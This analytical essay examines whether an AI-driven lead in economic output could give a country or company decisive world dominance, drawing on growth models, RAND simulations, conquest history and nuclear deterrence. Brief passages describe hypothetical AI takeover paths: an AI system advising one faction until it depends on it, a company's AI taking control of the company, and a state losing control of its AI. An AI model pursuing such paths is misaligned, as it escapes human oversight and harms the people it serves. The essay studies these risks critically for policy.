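A lead based on technology might not last. Growth has to slow eventually because useful discoveries and energy are limited. Once the leader stopped advancing, others could catch up by copying its technology.

Davidson suggests that the leader could avoid this by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the energy in the solar system, the others could match its technology and still have only a ninth of its resources. In this case, claiming space would make the lead permanent but not larger.

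Expanding into space would enlarge the lead only if the race for space were winner-take-all. In Tullock's contest function, a country with 60% of resources would expect to get 60% of what it competed for if the exponent were 1, and 98% if it were 10. Nobody knows which exponent is closer to the truth. A country that expanded there first might be able to keep others out, but the others would know this and have a strong reason to stop it. A 1967 treaty forbids states from claiming territory in space, though it would do little to restrain a state that no longer feared the others.

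### Could a company do it?

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might gain by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. This monopoly would give it almost all of the world's intellectual labour. To produce more than half of world output, it would also need to acquire factories, robots and other physical capital before a competitor caught up.

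He puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, far too much for any company to buy. Suppose instead that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital, more than seven times the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and has nine months left before its monopoly ends. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has. But Davidson's own estimate is that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need nearly nine years to reach $400 trillion. The calculation also holds the rest of the world's capital constant while the company's grows.

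Davidson originally bet against monthly doubling. He later added that the timeline should start after a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, because the company would have much better AI by then. He now thinks the scenario is more plausible than he did at first, but still unlikely.

One advantage a company has over a country is that its managers can refuse any deal that would help competitors catch up. But it operates under governments that can tax it, sue it or seize its factories, and that would have strong security reasons to do so. A supplier such as ASML could also demand a large share of the profits, because if the company refused, the supplier would only have to wait a few months for another customer with equally good AI.

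### RAND's model of two blocs

The same question can be asked without assuming that anyone has more than half of output. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models a leading and a following bloc and asks whether the gaps between them close or widen. He uses "decisive economic advantage" for a situation in which an early lead feeds on itself and the follower cannot restore the balance in time. The model tracks three main gaps:

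- The technology gap, in how good each bloc's AI is, shrinks as the follower copies, but can grow by itself if better AI helps to build still better AI. It also grows with the deployment gap, because a bloc learns by using AI.
- The deployment gap, in how widely each bloc uses AI, grows with the technology gap, because better AI is worth using for more tasks. It shrinks as the leader runs out of new uses or of hardware.
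- The hardware gap grows with the income gap, because a richer bloc can build more chip factories and data centres. Otherwise it tends to shrink as the follower builds its own.

These gaps, together with ordinary capital, determine the difference in income per person. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, that it does what its operators want, and that each bloc acts as a single economy.

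In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. Suppose both gaps would close if left to themselves, the technology gap at a rate a and the deployment gap at a rate b. If the deployment gap feeds the technology gap at a rate β, and the technology gap feeds the deployment gap at a rate ρ, then both gaps close when

a × b > β × ρ

and widen when the inequality is reversed. For example, if a is 15% a year and b is 20%, their product is 0.03. With β at 0.1 and ρ at 0.2, the other product is 0.02 and the follower catches up. With both at 0.2, it is 0.04 and the leader pulls away. If the technology gap feeds itself instead of shrinking, the leader always pulls away in this case.

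As in the loop between market power and political power, the threshold in this condition is a level of feedback strength rather than a share of output. A leader with a small head start pulls away if the feedback is strong enough, and a leader with 90% of output loses ground if it is too weak.

Scarce hardware slows the leader's deployment of AI at first, but a richer bloc can spend more on hardware, use more AI, learn from using it and become richer still. If technology and deployment are already reinforcing each other, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but cannot stop it.

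### What the simulations assume

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The table shows the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment adjusts | Gaps close | Gaps widen, income under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
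| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The gaps widened in about 80% of runs whatever the head start, and a longer head start mainly made the final gap larger. The outcomes in the fourth column are much milder than those in the fifth because the leader's income averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's. A 100-fold income gap requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year for 20 years. With that gap, a leader with a quarter of the follower's population, roughly the ratio between the United States and China, would have 96% of their combined output.

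These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the values Sytsma assumed. The most important is the technology gap's effect on itself, which Sytsma drew uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5. About 62% of that range is above zero, so in most runs AI progress was self-reinforcing by assumption. That alone is enough to widen the gaps in this model.

The upper limit is also largely a guess. Sytsma starts with an estimate that AI software improves at a rate of about 1.4 a year and assumes that automated research would quadruple that rate, adding 4.2 a year. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains a lasting advantage over the follower. Multiplying 4.2 by a half and a quarter gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. If a tenth of the speed-up lasted instead of a quarter, the limit would be about 0.2.

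Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included self-reinforcing AI progress. The other 82 reached it mostly by reinvesting income in hardware. Roughly 78% of the estimated 2,500 runs with self-reinforcing progress reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 or 6% of the estimated 1,500 without it. Someone who gave self-reinforcing progress a 10% chance but accepted the rest of the model would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13% instead of the model's 51%.

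Sytsma shows that dominance is possible in the model without an intelligence explosion. Nearly half of the runs without self-reinforcing progress still diverged, since only about 20% of all runs converged. But few of them diverged quickly, and slower divergence would give followers and third countries more time to respond.

### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could avoid a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader had five times its income. Under one policy, "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and slows its research. Under the other, "ecosystem containment", the follower limits the spread of the leader's AI to other countries, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows the percentage of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented within 20 years.

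| Policy and strength | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

The weak results in the middle column are partly due to how Sytsma defined the policies. Medium denial lowers the technology gap's effect on itself by 0.04, but that effect could be as high as 0.5. In most of these runs the effect stayed positive, so the gap kept widening. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs.

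Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than the strength of denial. In the self-reinforcing case, strong denial prevented about a quarter of 100-fold gaps when it began early. But without self-reinforcing progress, strength made the difference between 30 and 93% even after a fivefold gap had opened. The simulations also assume that the follower can deny the leader something. A bloc with a fifth of its rival's income could do so only if it controlled an input that the rival could not quickly replace.

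### How followers caught up before

In the model, the follower copies at a constant rate however far behind it is. Sytsma notes that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but finite instead of growing forever. Its final size would depend heavily on how much stronger catch-up became. Suppose the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's initially grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year. If catch-up lowers that rate by 5 percentage points for each unit of the ratio's natural logarithm, the gap stops growing at about 55-fold. If it lowers the rate by 20 points, the gap stops at less than threefold.

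Some historical evidence suggests that countries far behind the leader catch up faster. China started much poorer than the United States but passed it in output measured at purchasing power parity, and Britain, the first country to industrialise, never produced much more than a tenth of world output.

But many countries have not caught up. In the 1990s, the economist J. Bradford De Long found that countries closed about 2% of the gap to their own long-run growth paths each year, a rate that halves the gap in 35 years. Yet he also found that differences in output per head across the world were still increasing, because poor countries invested less and so were approaching lower paths. A country that is behind can copy those ahead, but it still needs the savings, skills and institutions to do so.

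AI use so far has been higher in richer countries. Anthropic (2025) found that people in Singapore used its AI 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's population, and people in Canada 2.9 times. If the countries that use AI most also gain most from it, the economic convergence of recent decades could reverse. These figures cover only Anthropic's products, which the company does not sell in China.

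Models can also show a lead shrinking. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates China and the United States. The United States keeps its lead while AI assists workers, but China gains ground once AI systems produce goods and services by themselves, because the number and ability of Chinese AI systems grow quickly in the model.

### Will growth accelerate at all?

The argument that a leader could outgrow everyone also depends on growth speeding up as the economy gets larger. World growth has sped up over several thousand years. *Superexponential* (Roodman 2020) fits a statistical model to estimates of world output over millennia and asks whether farming and industry were one-off jumps or parts of a continuing acceleration. A series of one-off jumps could still look like smooth acceleration, but it would not imply that another jump is coming. World growth has also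 been slower since the 1970s than in the two decades before.

Growth may accelerate less than in Davidson's equation, where the growth rate is proportional to output. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one estimate for the period since 10,000 BC has the growth rate proportional to output raised to the power 0.55. Growth is still superexponential with any power above zero. But under this estimate, a leader starting with 60% of world output would reach 90% only after world output had grown about 39-fold, compared with 11-fold under Davidson's equation. The estimate also relies on rough guesses of ancient output.

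Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* objects that runaway growth depends on a "knife edge". In the simplest models, output is proportional to capital raised to a power α. If α is exactly 1, a country that invests a constant fraction of its output grows at a constant rate. Growth accelerates without limit if α is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The same threshold applies to shares when economies are isolated: the larger of two economies grows faster and gains share if α is above 1, while the smaller grows faster and catches up if α is below 1. Even slightly diminishing returns therefore reverse Davidson's conclusion, unless new technology offsets them.

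The objection is weaker as an argument against fast growth. If α is 0.9, capital can grow a thousandfold before the growth rate falls by half. A leader that starts with 60% of output needs increasing returns only until the world economy has grown roughly elevenfold, if it can also stop others from copying it.

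## Whether any share of output is enough to dominate the world

A country that had outgrown all the others would own most of the world's factories and robots, but other governments could still refuse its orders. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. As the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* points out, an actor with this capacity might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck. Bostrom also thought a human organisation might hold back because it disliked risk, was unsure of its lead or could not get its own members to cooperate.

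Domination also comes in degrees. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a leader that uses its advantage to shut down every other country's AI programme, which would take much less than governing eight billion people.

### Conquerors who started with almost nothing

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 post that a small force with a tiny fraction of the world's resources can occasionally conquer a large part of it. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Two years later he took Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese, seized ports around the Indian Ocean, the busiest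 trading region in the world.

Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' weapons were better than their enemies', but not by enough to explain these victories. Albuquerque sometimes faced opponents with more cannon than he had. Kokotajlo guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had learned from earlier conquests such as the Canary Islands. He warned readers that he was not a historian, but in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

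Historians give more weight to local allies and disease. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) treats the idea that a handful of exceptional adventurers carried out the conquest as a myth. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés made his final assault on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards were therefore about 1% of the attacking army, which may have been as large as the defending one. The historian Ross Hassig argues that the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, were using the Spaniards to defeat an old enemy.

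It remains puzzling that the 1% ended up ruling the other 99%. One reason is that the native states had never been on the same side. Each made its own bargain with the newcomers, who could call on more ships and settlers from Spain. Spanish rule also took much longer than two years to establish. Tlaxcala kept its own government and special privileges under the Spanish, and the last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697.

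Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with a Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, and it killed the new Aztec emperor within months. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to the civil war that he exploited. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox struck Cortés's allies too, and that neither plague nor civil war helped Albuquerque. The point about Albuquerque is good, but he also attempted less, since he held ports and left the empires behind them alone. He failed to take Aden in 1513, and by mid-century large quantities of spices were again reaching Europe through the Red Sea.

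Kokotajlo also claims that the conquistadors had few failures, which is too generous. Several hundred Spaniards set out to conquer Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. Chinese fleets drove off the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522. Much of the evidence for the invaders' cunning also comes from their own accounts. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war. Cortés had sailed against orders, so he had a particular reason to impress the king with his skill.

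These cases show that a conqueror can start with a small share of resources if its victims are divided and it can recruit some of them. But these were regional conquests, and nobody has dominated the whole world from any starting share. Kokotajlo thinks an AI system could follow a similar path by advising one human faction against another until that faction depended on its advice.

### Taking power before output grows

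If conquest can start from a small share, economic statistics may give little warning of it. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI could shift power irreversibly before it noticeably raises world output. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to build factories and robots to use it. A political faction might need only one very capable system to shift power, even if it cost $1 million a day to run. That is $365 million a year, or about 0.0003% of world output.

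He finds a precedent in European expansion. World growth didn't accelerate markedly until around 1850, but by 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans. He thinks it was already clear by then that Western powers would prevail.

This is hard to reconcile with how much of the world economy Europeans did not yet control. On Maddison's figures, India and China produced nearly half of world output in 1700, and Europeans held only trading posts and small coastal territories there. The East India Company began its conquest of Bengal in 1757, and Britain first defeated China during the Industrial Revolution. The precedent therefore supports the narrower claim that sea power and conquest in the Americas came before fast growth. Kokotajlo says that his arguments are not conclusive and that the shift in power could also come years after growth speeds up.

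### Whether gradual progress can give a decisive lead

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one AI developer could gain a decisive lead even without a sudden jump in AI, if progress resembled the Industrial Revolution but was 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

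In the later review, he withdrew the core of this argument because he had confused a lead measured in years with a lead measured in ideas. Suppose a decisive lead requires 3,000 useful ideas that nobody else has, which is 30 years of progress when the world discovers 100 a year. At that rate, a company with 300 such ideas is three years ahead. If the world starts discovering 1,000 a year, the same 300 put it less than four months ahead. The company still needs 3,000, so faster progress has not brought it any closer to a decisive lead.

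If everyone can use all ideas except the discoveries the company hides, and nobody rediscovers those, the company must make and hide enough discoveries of its own for its lead to grow.

| Share of new ideas that the company hides | Years to a decisive lead, progress 10 times faster | Years, progress 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 9 | 0.9 |

Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is possible, and guesses that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start would probably get one. In this calculation, the company gets one only at speeds near the top of his range. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose picture of gradual progress Kokotajlo was using, agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

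### The United States from 1945 to 1949

One reader of the review suggested that an AI system with resources worth more than half of world GDP could probably take over the world by military force alone. No state has ever reached that level. The United States came closest after the Second World War, but estimates of its share differ widely. They include figures from the economic historian Paul Bairoch, Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), and a 1948 memorandum by the American diplomat George Kennan.

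| Total | American share | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| World output at PPP, 1950 | 27% | Maddison |
| World production of goods of all types, 1945 | a third | Kennedy |
| World manufacturing, 1953 | 45% | Bairoch |
| World manufacturing, 1945 | more than half | Kennedy |
| World wealth, 1948 | about half | Kennan |

People who say that the United States produced half of the world's output in 1945 are probably confusing output with manufacturing or wealth. The American share at market exchange rates would have been higher than Maddison's 27%, but it is hard to calculate because the war had left many countries without usable statistics. The United States probably did account for most of the world's manufacturing, and it had all of the world's nuclear weapons until the Soviet test of August 1949.

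Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes these years as a chance for the United States to become an unchallengeable world government by building up its arsenal, threatening the Soviet Union and, if necessary, attacking it. Whether the United States had that chance depends on how many bombs it could drop and what they would have achieved.

The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the American stockpile was nine bombs in July 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in July 1948, none of them assembled. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and still won, and the committee did not expect the attack to make it surrender or to stop its army from advancing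 into Western Europe.

Even if the Soviet Union had surrendered, the United States would have had a vast country to police. About 350,000 American troops occupied Japan at the end of 1945, roughly 5 for every thousand Japanese, and the emperor had told his people to cooperate. The Soviet Union had about 175 million people, so occupying it at the same rate would have taken some 875,000 troops. At 20 per thousand, which the RAND analyst James Quinlivan later suggested for places with serious unrest, it would have taken 3.5 million. American forces had shrunk from 12 million in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947.

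War-weariness and domestic politics caused much of that reduction. In January 1946, soldiers overseas demonstrated to be sent home, and Congress wanted lower taxes. Military spending fell from 42% of national income in 1943 to about 4% of output in 1948. The government could have reversed the cuts, as it did when the Korean War began in 1950, but it would have had to persuade voters to support starting another war, against a recent ally.

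American leaders also had moral objections. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, rejected a preventive attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. It also said that atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet government give in. Moral objections are easier to hold when an attack seems likely to fail anyway, so the paper can't show which reason mattered more.

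Later years are a better test because by 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had about 120 and few aircraft that could reach American cities. President Eisenhower privately raised the possibility of preventive war that year, but his government formally rejected it in 1954. A shortage of bombs cannot explain that decision. The values of American leaders may explain it, but so may the danger to Western Europe, which Soviet forces could still have bombed or overrun, and the difficulty of controlling what was left of the Soviet Union.

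The United States probably lacked a decisive strategic advantage for most of its nuclear monopoly, despite its huge share of manufacturing. It may have come closer to having one a few years later, although its share of world output was no larger by then.

### How nuclear retaliation protects weaker states

A state has a secure second strike if, after any attack, it would still have enough nuclear weapons to destroy the attacker's cities. Such a state doesn't need to match the attacker's resources, because the attacker would lose more from a war than it could gain. The table shows how many warheads would get through if the attacker stopped most of them, either by destroying them before launch or by shooting them down. The last column treats each warhead's chance of getting through as independent of the others'.

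| Defender's warheads | Expected to arrive if 95% are stopped | If 99% are stopped | Share to stop for a 90% chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 99% |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 600 | 30 | 6 | 99.98% |

Nuclear weapons make conquering a state that has them so dangerous that even an enormous advantage in output may be no help. China has about 600 warheads. North Korea may have about 50, though it produces roughly 0.02% of world output. Nuclear weapons do not protect a state from every kind of pressure, however, since sanctions have made North Korea much poorer.

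Supporters of what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine" think advanced AI could remove this protection. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that whoever leads in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will have a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. AI might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or disable the computers that control them. Robot factories might also build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

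Output could matter again if a country grew rich enough to buy interceptors in very large numbers. America's present interceptors against long-range missiles cost roughly $70 million each, so a thousand for each of 600 warheads would cost $42 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. An economy that had grown a hundredfold could easily afford them. But they would not stop a bomb that arrived by ship, and a rival could respond with decoys or more missiles while the leading country was still building its defences.

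According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the bargaining theorist James Fearon argues that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome countermeasures to these methods. Other sceptics expect spies to copy any breakthrough quickly. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can know in advance whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent. They suggest that people trying to guess may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them.

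An attack on command systems is probably the more serious threat, because it could stop many warheads at once. The table's calculation assumes this cannot happen. But a weak state that feared such an attack could set its weapons to launch automatically, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system, which would make an accidental war more likely. Rendall and colleagues add that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

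Nobody can settle this dispute with present evidence. Nor could a leading actor settle it by experiment, because it could fully test a disarming attack only by launching one. Even if its AI advisers were 95% sure of success, it would still face a one-in-twenty chance of losing its cities. It could therefore have a decisive strategic advantage and never be confident enough to use it.

Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance doctrine also depends on the leading country keeping control of its AI. If it lost control, the AI system would have the advantage, and the country's share of output would not protect it.

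### Sabotage and preventive war

Rivals can act before a leader has such an advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the leading states already face what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, others would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Each state should therefore expect its own bid to fail, which gives it a reason not to make one.

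The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, when it knows what has happened. A saboteur instead has to recognise a dangerous AI project and damage it before it succeeds, which requires good intelligence and some agreement about what counts as dangerous.

The critics whom Rendall and colleagues cite doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's AI research. The leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either bombing the other over research that looks harmless. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

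Such evidence would matter because the value of sabotage to a state depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to gain a decisive lead. Suppose the state would lose 1,000 units if the rival gained that lead, and sabotage has a 30% chance of preventing this. If the state thinks the rival otherwise has a 10% chance of getting the lead, sabotage is worth 30 units to it, and a small risk of retaliation is enough to deter it. If it puts the chance at 80%, sabotage is worth 240 units, and deterring it takes a larger risk. This calculation assumes that successful sabotage stops the rival permanently, but it may only cause a delay, since the rival would keep its researchers and could build new data centres.

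The history of attacks on nuclear programmes gives the critics some support. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, when neither country had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964 but did not. After the 1981 attack, Iraq expanded its effort in secret. The 2007 attack appears to have ended Syria's programme, so sabotage can work against a weak state that depends on a single site.

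Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island, which could make a preventive war more likely. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. A government might then fight over a chokepoint in the AI supply chain without deciding to attack a rival's AI laboratory.

### Alliances against a leader, and governments against companies

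Threatened states could also combine against the leader, for instance by withholding lithography machines and critical minerals. But a large share of resources does not by itself provoke such an alliance. In 1949 ten West European countries and Canada formed an alliance with the United States, although it was by far the richest state in the world. They were more afraid of the Soviet Union, which had a smaller economy but a large army close by. The political scientist Stephen Walt concluded from cases like this that states combine against threats, which depend on distance and intentions as well as size.

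A country that leads in AI might try to prevent a hostile alliance by offering its rivals a deal. Aschenbrenner suggests that, once an American victory is certain, the United States should promise China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on Chinese AI. China would have to believe that the United States would keep the promise even after China lost the power to enforce it. The rising state in Fearon's model has the same difficulty making a believable promise. Rendall and colleagues say advanced AI might help states make binding commitments, but nobody has shown how to do this between great powers.

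A leading company would first have to deal with its own government. In 1946 Congress gave the American government ownership of all material that could fuel a nuclear weapon and tight control over information about making one. A government might do something similar with AI if it thought a company was close to a decisive advantage. But it would need legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it.

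Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the United States government through lobbying and activism with the help of advanced AI, rather than by fighting it, perhaps after the company's own AI systems had taken control of the company. The company could then use the state's army and taxes, however small its own share of output had been. Studies suggest that campaign money does little to change votes, which is a reason for doubt, but they cover human lobbyists, and AI may be more persuasive.

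The government might also be too slow to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times faster. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to act before AI progress accelerates, for example by spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democracies so that no company or country controls them all.
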